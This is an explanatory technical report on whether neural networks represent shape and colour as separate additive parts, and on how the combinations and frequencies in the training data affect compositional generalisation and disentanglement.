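# Whether neural networks represent shape and colour separately when training data combines them freely

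## What it means to represent shape and colour separately

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into lists of numbers, called its representation of the input, and computes its answer from them. When inputs vary in several ways, as pictures of coloured shapes do, the representation can take two broad forms. In a factorised representation, one part depends only on colour and another only on shape, so the colour part is the same for a red square and a red circle. In a joint representation, the network encodes each combination of shape and colour as its own item, so the representations of a red square and a red circle need not have anything in common.

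Researchers usually study this with a grid, such as one with four colours (red, blue, green, black) and four shapes (square, circle, triangle, star). Colour and shape are properties, red and square are values of those properties, and each of the sixteen cells is a combination. An experimenter trains the network on some combinations and holds out the rest, making sure that every colour and every shape still appears in training. A correct answer on a held-out combination is an example of compositional generalisation, because the network saw both values in training but never together.

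### Activations, features and directions

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of these activations, so it can easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. Extracting other information takes more layers.

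A feature is a property of the input that activations track, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the colour red. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, but they treat each feature as having a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A feature's direction can lie along a single neuron's axis, but it doesn't have to. Computing "red" from pixels can be arbitrarily complicated, but the step from features to activations has to be linear.

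Applied to the grid, this gives the definition of a factorised representation that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use, here with the average written out separately:

activation(colour, shape) = average + part(colour) + part(shape)

A network represents shape and colour separately if its activation for each object is the sum of one vector for the shape and one for the colour. With four shapes and four colours, eight vectors determine the activations for all sixteen combinations. Changing a square into a circle shifts the activation by the same vector whatever the colour. In a joint representation, that shift can depend on the colour, so describing the activations generally takes sixteen vectors, one per combination.

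### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew up four ways in which neurons could encode coloured shapes, running from "local" to highly "distributed". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, takes the same four codes and argues that they differ along two lines rather than one. Composition means building the code for an object out of features for its separate values. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. (The word also has an older sense, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky: the plain adding together of representations.)

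For the four-by-four grid, with neurons that are either on or off, the codes sort as follows.

| | Each feature has its own neuron | Features share neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features are pairs ("red square") | Local code: 16 neurons | Dense code: 4 neurons |
| Features are values ("red", "square") | Semi-local code: 8 neurons | Semi-distributed code: as few as 4 neurons |

The local code uses one computing element for each entity, the scheme that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called the most straightforward in *Distributed Representations*. It is wasteful but very flexible, because a neuron in the next layer can respond to any set of combinations. In Olah's example, a neuron responds to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A neuron can also respond to "red" by adding up the four neurons for red things. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier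 trained on the activations to predict a property, will therefore find "red" in this code easily. Olah nevertheless thinks it wrong to credit the code with a red feature. The reason is that if training never includes a red star, a probe that learns to add up the neurons for red squares, red circles and red triangles learns nothing about the neuron for red stars.

In a semi-local code, which has one neuron per value, a red star switches on the "red" neuron and the "star" neuron, both already used in training. The next layer can read "red", "star" or, by requiring both neurons at once, "red star". However, it cannot pick out every arbitrary set of combinations by adding a number for the colour to a number for the shape. For example, to pick out only black circles and white triangles, both would have to score above some threshold, and black triangles and white circles below it. No choice of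 numbers achieves this, because each pair contains one black, one white, one circle and one triangle, so the two pairs have the same total score.

The dense code gives each pair an arbitrary pattern of on and off across four neurons, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Red square might be 0110 and red circle 1011. This saves many neurons, but a weighted sum cannot in general pick out a colour or a shape, because the patterns for red things need not have anything in common. The code also has no patterns for objects in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

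Thorpe's semi-distributed code mixes the two strategies. In Olah's version, neurons A and B fire together for green, and D and E fire together for square. Each neuron alone carries little information, but the combination A+B is a direction that represents green for every shape. On the four-by-four grid, this code can use as few as two neurons for colour and two for shape, the same total as the dense code. Whether a code is factorised therefore depends on whether its patterns combine separate parts for colour and shape, not on how many neurons it uses.

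### Why composition and superposition compete

A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different pattern for each of the 2^n combinations, so n cannot exceed m. Eight neurons can then represent at most eight features. If only one feature occurs at a time, each feature needs just one pattern, so eight neurons can represent 256 features, though reading them back takes a non-linear step. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways of using the exponentially many patterns.

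In coloured shapes, some features exclude each other and others combine freely. An object has only one colour and one shape at a time, so only 16 of the 256 conceivable mixtures of four colours and four shapes ever occur. Because two colours never occur together, colours can share neurons with each other. But any colour can occur with any shape, and representing all 16 combinations takes every on-off pattern of a four-neuron layer.

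In a dataset with fewer combinations, red might occur only with squares and circles, blue only with circles and triangles, green only with triangles and stars, and black only with stars and squares. Three neurons can represent these eight combinations, with two for the colour and a third to distinguish the two shapes that occur with it. The third neuron is off for a red square and on for a red circle, but off for a blue circle, so its meaning depends on the colour. The gaps in the data thus allow a smaller code that is partly joint. This is the simplest reason to suspect that the choice of training combinations could affect the form of the representation.

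Real networks have continuous activations and usually far more dimensions than this toy example needs, so the pressure on them is weaker. Elhage and colleagues did show the trade-off in very small trained networks. Their network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The interference was tolerable because rare features seldom occur together, and because the network's last step, which sets negative numbers to zero, removed some of it. A purely linear version never stored extra features this way. The experiment varied how rare the features were, not which pairings were missing, so it supports the general claim that features compete for space,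 but only indirectly supports the explanation based on missing pairings.

### What each form costs

A factored representation needs fewer dimensions than a joint one, and the difference grows quickly with the number of properties. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference for networks that predict the next item in a sequence, where the activations have to represent the network's uncertainty about hidden states. A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination. For the four-by-four grid, that takes 15 dimensions, one fewer than the number of cells because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation tracks colour and shape separately and takes 3 + 3 = 6. For the five hidden processes in their experiments, each with a three-dimensional state, a joint representation takes 242 dimensions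 and a factored one takes 10. Their definition is stricter than the additive formula above because it also requires the parts to lie in orthogonal subspaces (at right angles to one another).

Representing shape and colour separately preserves all the information only if the two are independent given what the network has observed. If a blurred picture shows either a red square or a blue circle, with even odds, separate records would hold "half red, half blue" and "half square, half circle", but lose the fact that red goes with square. A network trained on data where colour predicts shape can therefore benefit from keeping some joint structure, even if it is less efficient.

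Representing properties separately can also reduce the data a network needs. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate that for K properties of N values each, a network with a joint representation needs about N^K samples, while one that has learned that the properties are independent might need as few as K × N. For five properties of ten values, that is 100,000 samples against 50. The second figure is an ideal because it assumes the network has already learned this independence, and whether a network can do so from a sparse sample of the possible combinations is disputed.

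### Structure, performance and coverage

Work in this area often conflates whether a representation is factorised, whether the network gets held-out combinations right, and what proportion of the possible shape-colour combinations training has to include for either to happen.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace part of the confusion to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as evidence about how the mind represents sentences. But most benchmarks that cite them test only behaviour, and good behaviour doesn't establish how a network represents its inputs. Animal psychologists found a similar problem when some animals that seemed to grasp "same" and "different" turned out to be responding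 to how varied the display was. Poor behaviour is also ambiguous, because one component of a network may hold well-structured representations that a later component fails to use.

*Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025) describes networks that received properties like colour and shape already separated in their input and still failed on new combinations. The networks memorised the training data, which overwrote the separated inputs, and they produced a blend of memorised states when given a new combination. Liang and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that separate representations help with new combinations, while several found little correlation.

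*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves the converse, that success on the whole grid requires additive, orthogonal parts. Its definition of success is strict. A linear classifier on top of the representation must label every cell correctly after training on any permitted subset of cells, and its probabilities must be the same whichever subset is used. The theorem doesn't cover a network that does well on held-out cells after one particular training run, and such a network may succeed with a different kind of representation.

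How many combinations the training data must cover depends on what the training is for. Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that once features are factorised, and the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that is right on all the rest. Training a network to develop such features took far more in their experiments, over 75% of all possible combinations.

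### The coverage hypothesis in two strengths

Coverage is the fraction of all possible combinations that occur in training, and balance is how equal their frequencies are. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a training set may include every combination but draw 90% of its pictures from four of them, or it may include only four combinations in equal numbers. The number of partners per value, k, is how many values of the other property a given value occurs with.

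The strong form of the coverage hypothesis is that networks perform well on combinations of shape and colour only if training covers those combinations almost completely and evenly. If so, performance should suffer when many combinations are missing from training, even if every shape and colour is familiar, and when some combinations are much more frequent than others, even if none is missing. The weak form is that each shape need only appear with enough colours, and each colour with enough shapes. This form is hard to refute until someone specifies how many are enough, or how that number grows with the number of shapes and colours.

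On a small grid, seeing each colour and shape with a few partners means seeing most of the combinations. With four colours and four shapes, three partners per value cover 75% of the grid, but on a grid of 100 by 100 they cover only 3%. Whether networks need a few partners per value or most of the combinations therefore matters mainly on large grids, which real data resembles. Uselis and colleagues tabulated nouns against adjectives in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, and found most of the cells empty; "melted apple" is one of their examples of a pairing that rarely or never occurs. If networks need most of the combinations, those trained on such collections should be unreliable on most of the inputs they could be given.

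Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) come close to stating the weak form in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*. They trained networks to answer questions about rendered scenes of blocks, each time removing one pair of attributes, such as rubber cylinders, from all training images and questions. Extra training data did not close the accuracy gap between familiar pairs and the missing one, which settled at 5 to 6 percentage points on average. The gap was 7 to 14 points when the two attributes had 6 possible combinations, but typically near zero when they had 16 or more.

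This is weaker support than it looks. Each training set lacked only one pair, so coverage was high throughout, from 75% of a four-cell grid to 96% of a 24-cell one, and rose with the number of combinations. The number of partners per value also fits the result poorly. The blocks came in only two sizes, so removing "large cyan" left cyan with one partner, "small", but grids of that size showed almost no gap. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the largest grids always involved colour, which may simply be an easy property.

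In this report, a cell of the grid counts as covered only if it occurred in training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" more broadly, for the set of inputs that can be reached from the training examples by swapping fragments that the data has shown to be interchangeable. That set can include inputs absent from training.

### Consequences for interpretability

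The distinction matters to researchers trying to work out how a trained network functions, because it affects how many parts they would have to examine. With ten properties of ten values each, a factorised representation has 100 parts, which a person could in principle go through one at a time. A joint representation could have up to ten billion. Olah considers factorised representations nearly a precondition for understanding networks at all. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a long list of feature directions, hope to find one entry for "red" and one for "square" rather than a separate entry for every pairing the network has stored.

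## Choosing which combinations the network is trained on

An experimenter testing for a factorised representation has to choose how large a grid of shapes and colours to use, how many of its cells to train on and which cells to hold out. The last choice matters because some training sets leave the held-out cells undetermined even if the representation is perfectly additive, while others determine the whole grid from a small fraction of its cells.

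### Grid size, partners and coverage

If colour and shape each have n values, and each value is paired with k values of the other attribute, training includes n × k of the n² possible combinations, a coverage of k/n. Uselis and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments around n and k. With four colours, four shapes and two pairings per value, training includes 8 of the 16 combinations. Each combination appears in many pictures because the objects also vary in position and rotation, which the network doesn't have to output. With 8 positions and 12 rotations, the 8 combinations yield 768 pictures.

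The effects of coverage and number of partners are easy to confuse when comparing grids of different sizes. If an experimenter holds out one partner per value, going from three values to ten raises coverage from 67% to 90% and the number of partners from two to nine, so an improvement could come from either change.

*Curiosity-Driven Development* avoids this by keeping coverage fixed.

In that study, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and training always included a third of the possible commands. Success on the other commands was 85.1% with the largest vocabulary (six verbs, six adjectives, five nouns) and 29% with the smallest (four, four and three), although the robot did equally well on trained commands with both. Coverage therefore can't be all that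 matters. Each verb occurred in an average of ten training commands in the largest version and four in the smallest, which may explain the difference, but the largest version also had 60 training commands against 16, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how many partners each word has.

The total number of training pictures also needs to stay the same regardless of how many shape-colour combinations they cover. Otherwise, a network trained on more combinations also gets more data.

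### Which cells to hold out

Every shape and colour in the test must also appear somewhere in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) calls this condition compositional support. If training contains nothing green, a test on green circles measures how the network handles a new colour rather than a new combination. Many designs meet this condition, and the main ones test different things.

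| Design | Cells trained on, 4 × 4 | Cells trained on, 10 × 10 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal band, two partners per value | 8 | 20 | Performance at a chosen k, with all values equally common |
| Random half of the grid | 8 | 50 | Performance at a chosen coverage, with no pattern to the gaps |
| One anchor plus single changes | 7 | 19 | Whether the network can combine two changes it has only seen separately |
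| Leaving out one cell | 15 | 99 | Whether the network can fill an isolated gap |
| Leaving out a range (one shape in half the colours) | 14 | 95 | Whether the network can extend a value to a region where it never occurred |

To build a diagonal band, the experimenter numbers the colours and shapes, then pairs each colour with the shape of the same number and the next k − 1 shapes, wrapping round at the end. With k = 2 on the four-by-four grid, this gives the eight combinations from the earlier example of a partly joint code, with red squares and circles, blue circles and triangles, and so on. No colour or shape is rarer than any other, so rarity can't explain a failure. With k = 1, each colour appears with only one shape, so a network can get both labels right by using colour alone or shape alone.

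A random subset doesn't depend on an arbitrary numbering, but it can miss values. Twenty random cells from a 10-by-10 grid leave out about two of the twenty colours and shapes on average. This is unlikely when the subset covers most of the grid, as in an earlier study by Schott and colleagues, cited by Uselis and colleagues in 2026, that trained on a random 70% of combinations. One version of the theorem by Uselis and colleagues, for properties with two values each, uses any set of just over half the grid. Such a set must include every value, because the cells without a given value make up only half the grid.

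The anchor design starts from one combination, such as a red square, and adds every combination that differs from it in one property. When only shape and colour vary, the training set contains all the red objects and all the squares. This design needs few combinations, but every blue object in training is a square, so a network can treat "blue square" as a single item without making a training error.

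Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lost in Latent Space* why leaving out one combination is a much easier test than leaving out a range. Their pictures vary in several properties, such as position and size. If the training data lacks only one exact combination of these properties, it still contains nearly identical pictures, and a network can interpolate between them. For the harder test, they removed every picture of a square in the right half of the frame, or every pill-shaped object in the blue and purple half of the colour scale. The training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The same group had earlier found that image-generating networks passed the easy test and failed the hard one. In the new experiments, the networks typically drew the right colour or position but the wrong shape. Since a missing range can be a small share of all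 combinations, a network can fail even when it is trained on most of them, if the missing ones are close together.

### The minimum for a factorised representation

Suppose that a network already has a factorised representation, and that an experimenter knows its activations for some of the cells. Because the parts add up, the known cells can give a missing one:

blue circle = blue square − red square + red circle

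The parts for red and square cancel, leaving those for blue and circle. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) apply the same arithmetic to photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. If training includes every combination except waterbirds on land, that one follows from the other three. Their classifier adds up one score per property. They prove that it extends to every combination this arithmetic can reach, and that no such guarantee is possible for the rest.

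A graph shows which held-out cells these sums can predict. It has a node for each colour and each shape, and a link between a colour and a shape if training includes their combination. If a path leads from a held-out cell's colour to its shape, an experimenter can predict the cell's activation by adding the activation for the first link, subtracting the second, adding the third and so on. The contributions of the colours and shapes in between cancel out.

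If no path of trained combinations connects a colour to a shape, the training data don't determine the predicted activations for that pair. For example, red and blue might occur only with squares and circles, and green and black only with triangles and stars. Adding any vector to the parts for red and blue, and subtracting it from the parts for square and circle, leaves the activations for all eight trained combinations unchanged. But it changes the prediction for a red triangle, and nothing in training favours one vector over another.

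All cells are therefore predictable only if the graph is connected. With n colours and m shapes, the graph starts as n + m separate nodes. Each link joins at most two pieces, so connecting them all takes at least n + m − 1 links. That is 44% of the cells on a four-by-four grid (7 of 16), 19% on a 10-by-10 grid (19 of 100) and 2% on a 100-by-100 grid (199 of 10,000). The anchor design uses this minimum number of links.

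High coverage doesn't guarantee a connected graph. On a 10-by-10 grid, the training set could consist of only red squares and every combination of the other nine colours with the other nine shapes. That covers 82 of the 100 cells but leaves red circles undetermined.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) named this condition connected support in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. In their example, each task mixes two of six modules, which are sets of network weights. Training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers every module, but the network can't be expected to solve a task that mixes 1 and 6. Adding the pair 3–4 connects the two groups, and a network that fits the training tasks perfectly then solves every mixture. Their proof is for networks with a modular architecture of the right size, though Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) showed in *Scaling can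 lead to compositional generalization* that tasks of this kind require connected support whatever the architecture.

The count of n + m − 1 also assumes exact activations. In practice, an experimenter estimates them from a limited number of pictures, and the errors add up along the path. In the anchor design, every held-out cell is three links away, so its prediction has three times the error variance of a single cell, if the errors are independent and equally large. On a 100-by-100 grid, a diagonal band with k = 2 uses 200 cells, almost the same as the anchor design's 199, but its furthest cells are 99 links away. Even the best estimate for those cells, which combines the routes in both directions, has about 50 times the variance of a single cell.

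### Whether two partners per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that two partners per value are enough, assuming that the representation is exactly additive and that the vectors for the values together span 2n − 1 dimensions, which is 7 for the four-by-four grid and 199 for the 100-by-100 one. They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail as the number of values grows. The proof also relies on having the same number of pictures in each trained cell.

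The proof has three steps:

1. Average the activations in each trained cell and subtract the overall average. Because every value occurs equally often, the average over the training cells equals the average over the whole grid.
2. Set each result equal to a colour part plus a shape part. This gives 2n equations for 2n unknown parts, which can be solved.
3. Build a classifier that reads the colour part and ignores the shape part, and another that does the reverse. The independence assumption makes this possible.

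The second step contains a small error that doesn't affect the result. Uselis and colleagues say that the 2n equations are independent, but one is redundant. The diagonal band forms a closed loop, from red to circle to blue to triangle and eventually back to red, and alternately adding and subtracting the cells around this loop always gives zero. The first step supplies the missing equation, because subtracting the average makes the colour parts sum to zero.

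A more serious problem is that the proposition's only condition is the number of partners, while the proof uses only the diagonal band, which is connected. In the earlier example, where red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and black only with triangles and stars, every value also has two partners. But the graph has two disconnected pieces, and requiring the parts to sum to zero doesn't fix this. Many linear classifiers fit the eight trained cells perfectly but give different answers for red triangles.

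Two partners per value are therefore enough only if the design is connected. The design is always connected if every value is paired with more than half of the other property's values, because two separate groups would need more values than exist. With fewer partners, the experimenter has to check that the design is connected.

### Covering every pair of three properties

Adding a third property, such as size, gives 27 combinations if each property has three values. If the representation is additive, an anchor and the six combinations that differ from it in one property determine all 27. An experimenter may also want the network to have seen every pair of values that appears in a held-out combination, such as a particular colour with a particular size. There are 27 possible pairs, and each combination contains three, so covering them all takes at least nine combinations. The following nine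 cover every pair exactly once.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | small | medium | large |
| Blue | medium | large | small |
| Green | large | small | medium |

Statisticians call this an orthogonal array. With four values per property, 16 of the 64 combinations do the same job.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a set in simulation. Each task required a robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. After training on 16 tasks that covered every pair of choices once, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks. After training on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, it succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set worked better than the full set, probably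 because the robot saw each task more often. These results are evidence against the strong form of the coverage hypothesis, at least for this kind of task.

The robot did much worse with sparser training sets. When trained on only four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and button, it did well on those four but succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the others. For a given number of training tasks, the robot generally did better on unseen tasks if more of the pairs in those tasks had occurred in training. In a simpler version with only objects and containers, a four-by-four grid, success levelled off at around 8 of the 16 tasks.

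Wang and colleagues also tried the nine-of-27 design with human demonstrations in a simulator. The robot succeeded in 11.67% of attempts at the nine seen tasks and 12.96% at the 18 unseen ones. It is encouraging that the success rate was no lower on unseen tasks, but this is weak evidence because the rate on seen tasks was already too low to fall much.

Training on only a few of the possible pairs isn't enough if the right action depends on the pair itself, because adding up separate responses to each part can't produce a rule about their combination. In another task, the robot had to keep its first object out of the container reserved for its second. When Wang and colleagues trained it on fewer pairings of first object and reserved container, while keeping the number of training tasks fixed, the robot put the first object in the reserved container more often on unseen tasks.

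### Using separate parts and forming them

Wang and colleagues supplied the object, container and button as separate parts of the instruction and used a frozen pretrained image encoder, so the robot didn't have to discover these properties itself. Their four-task experiment suggests that even with this help, a network can learn the individual skills without learning to select them separately. When they gave the network trained on four tasks one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success on the 60 tasks it hadn't originally been trained on rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A network trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did substantially worse.

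Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks to draw two simple shapes, one partly in front of the other, from a list of each shape's properties. The first network had separation built in. It drew each shape separately and combined the drawings by a fixed rule, while the second produced the whole picture at once. The training set was close to the anchor design, with one shape in a fixed setting while the other varied. On new pictures of the kind used in training, the first network explained 96% of the variation in the pixels and the second explained 95%. Over the whole range of combinations, the first still explained 95%, but the second scored −0.5 on a scale where always drawing the average picture scores 0. The second network explained 93% when its training set was sampled at random from the whole range, so it was capable of drawing the pictures.

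The choice of training combinations still mattered when separation was built into the network. In a narrow diagonal band of combinations, the two shapes were always in similar places, so the front one always hid part of the other. The first network scored 0.59 over the whole range when trained on this band, compared with about 0.95 when trained on a wider one.

A sparse training set can be enough for a network that already handles shape and colour separately, but far too small for one that has to learn to do so. The dispute over coverage is about this difference.

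## Choosing how often each combination appears

The designs above determine which combinations occur in training, and usually give each the same number of pictures. Uselis and colleagues (2025) sampled every trained combination equally, so their finding that networks need over 75% of the combinations concerns missing combinations, not rare ones. Real data has both missing and rare combinations. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, but a few stand on sand. According to the strong form of the coverage hypothesis, such unevenness does harm even when no combination is missing.

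### Support, independence and balance

The support of a training set is the set of combinations that occur in it, whatever their frequency. It is full if every colour occurs with every shape. Colour and shape are independent if knowing an object's colour doesn't help to predict its shape, which means that the frequency of each combination is the product of the frequencies of its two values. Even with only two colours and two shapes, a training set can have full support without independence, or independence without balance (equal frequencies for all combinations).

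| Training set | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Full support | Independent | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | yes | yes | yes |
| Uneven values | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | yes | yes | no |
| Uneven pairings | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | yes | no | no |
| Missing pairing | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% | no | no | yes |

In the third training set, 90% of red shapes are squares and 90% of blue shapes are circles. Scoring red and square as 1, and blue and circle as −1, gives a correlation of 0.8 between colour and shape. Squares and circles are equally common overall, so the uncertainty about the shape is 1 bit when the colour is unknown. Knowing the colour reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between colour and shape is about 0.53 bits.

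A network that uses only colour classifies shape correctly 90% of the time on this data. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations, it scores 50% because it gets every red circle and every blue square wrong. Its 10% error rate in training still pushes it to learn about shape. If the two rare combinations each made up 0.5% of the data, a network using only colour would be right 99% of the time, and its errors would push it much less, even though all four combinations would still appear.

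### Methods that assume independence

For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 networks to study how correlations between properties in the training data affect the learned representation. The networks were variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuild the picture from them. Training also pushes the latents towards statistical independence, in the hope that the representation will be disentangled, meaning that each latent tracks a single property.

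In one set of rendered scenes, the experimenters correlated object size with viewing angle. A setting, σ, controlled how quickly pairings became rarer away from the diagonal of the grid. In the table below, the middle column is calculated from their sampling formula, and the last column is their score for how hard it is to separate size from angle in the latents. Pairs of uncorrelated properties scored about 0.09 throughout.

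| σ | Frequency of the rarest pairing, relative to the commonest | Entanglement of size and angle |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 |

At σ = 0.2 the extreme pairings are effectively missing. At σ = 0.4 they all still occur, but the entanglement score is triple its value without correlation, so including every pairing doesn't prevent entanglement in these methods. The effect was much smaller in two other image datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20 at the strongest correlation.

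The methods are partly responsible for this entanglement because they assume that latents are independent. A network with independent latents for size and angle would generate large objects equally often at every angle, but size and angle are correlated in the training data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, only an entangled code can match the data's frequencies exactly.

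A code that is entangled in this sense can still be factorised. In the network they examined most closely, one latent followed size and angle rising together, and the other followed the difference between them. Each latent mixes the two properties, but the code can be the sum of a size part and an angle part, seen along rotated axes. The network rebuilt pictures of pairings that never appeared in training, and the latents for those pictures extended the grid that the training pictures formed. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled pictures cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17.

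### Asking only for full support

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, no longer required latents to be independent, only that any value of one can occur with any value of another. For each pair of latents, their method lists every combination of the values found in a batch of pictures. It then finds the combination whose nearest code in the batch is furthest away, and adds that distance to the quantity the network minimises. The latents can be correlated without penalty as long as the codes leave no large gaps among these combinations. The method checks only pairs of latents because no dataset of realistic size could contain every combination of many properties.

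On the same kind of rendered scenes, a standard method's disentanglement score fell from 71 out of 100 without correlations to 37 when three pairs of properties were correlated. Adding the new penalty raised these scores to 91 and 48. When one property was correlated with all the others, the penalty raised the score from 38 to 64, still well below the 91 reached without correlations.

However, these experiments don't isolate the effect of uneven frequency. For the correlated pairs, Roth and colleagues set σ to 0.1, which makes the most extreme pairings e⁵⁰ times rarer than the most common ones. No training run would include such a pairing, so some combinations were missing from the training data even though all had nonzero probability.

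A later method performed much better with correlations generated in the same way. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a score of 84 without correlations and 80 with three correlated pairs, averaged over three training runs. The method rewards parts that still make valid combinations when mixed by preset rules, and it doesn't assume independence. The comparison is across different networks, but it suggests that much of the earlier damage came from the methods' assumptions rather than from correlation itself.

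The independence assumption also fails when the properties are labelled, as *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out. In the 45% example, if one part of a code records colour and another records shape, the parts must share at least 0.53 bits of information. Forcing them to share none makes the network discard some information about colour or shape. A better target is conditional independence, where the parts are independent once the properties' values are given. Conditional independence also matters in the training data of transformers.

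### When neurons specialise

Neuroscientists have found that some neurons respond to a single property and others to a mixture. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied networks whose activations can't be negative and which keep their activations and weights small to save energy. They proved that if the properties are independent, each neuron in the most energy-efficient linear code responds to at most one property.

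In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that properties don't have to be independent for a network to represent them separately. Their argument depends on the bias, a constant that each neuron adds so that its activation never goes below zero. A neuron that mixes two properties needs a bias large enough for whichever combination in the data would push its activation lowest. If both properties can be at their lowest together, the neuron needs a large bias, which makes mixing inefficient, but a smaller bias is enough if that combination never occurs.

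Suppose red squares, red circles and blue circles each make up a third of the data and blue squares never occur. Energy here means the average squared activation.

- Two separate neurons, one with activation 1 for blue and one with activation 1 for square, are each active a third of the time. Together they use 0.67.
- A mixed neuron could add 1 for red and 1 for circle, giving 2 for red circles and 1 for the other two combinations. Since nothing in the data gives 0, it can subtract 1 throughout, and is then active only for red circles. It uses 0.33.

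Now let blue squares make up 1% of the data and the others 33% each. The mixed neuron can no longer subtract 1, because its activation for blue squares would be negative. Its energy rises to 1.98, while the separate neurons use 0.68. One rare combination has reversed the result. (The mixed neuron can't tell red squares from blue circles, so other neurons have to, but the proof shows that a saving of this kind is enough to make some mixing optimal.)

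The general condition for two properties treats their values as numbers s₁ and s₂ with an average of zero, oriented so that the minimum of each is no further from zero than its maximum. In the cheapest code, every neuron specialises if and only if, for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ · cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

The minimums depend only on which combinations occur. Once the values are centred, frequency matters only through the covariance. If all the extreme corners of the grid occur, the condition holds whatever the covariance. It therefore holds for the 45% example despite the correlation of 0.8, but the margin is small. Separate neurons for red and circle use 1.0, and a neuron that adds the two uses 1.1. If the rare cells are 0.5% each, the second figure falls to 1.01.

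Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in non-linear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the experimenters removed corners of the grid of answers, neurons began to mix the two properties. Correlations that created the same mutual information but kept every corner caused less mixing, and removing the diagonal caused none. A network trained on rendered images behaved similarly. In recurrent networks, which process sequences, making the corners rarer also reduced specialisation, though more slowly than removing them.

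A combination's rarity matters more when the network is allowed to make errors. The theorem requires the network to reproduce every input perfectly, so a combination that makes up a millionth of the data counts as much as a common one. In a further experiment, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, one of which appeared 1% of the time. The neurons specialised when the penalty for errors was heavy. With a lighter penalty, the network no longer reproduced the rare corner accurately, and its neurons mixed the properties.

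The theorem determines only whether the parts of a code that represent different properties use different neurons, as in Thorpe's semi-local code, or share them, as in his semi-distributed code. It doesn't determine whether a network has a factorised representation, because every code it compares is linear in the properties and so is already a sum of one part per property. It also works best for properties with an order, such as size. When colours and shapes are treated as categories, the grid of combinations has no middle, and the extension to such properties guarantees specialisation only if every combination occurs. It doesn't establish how much mixing a missing combination would cause.

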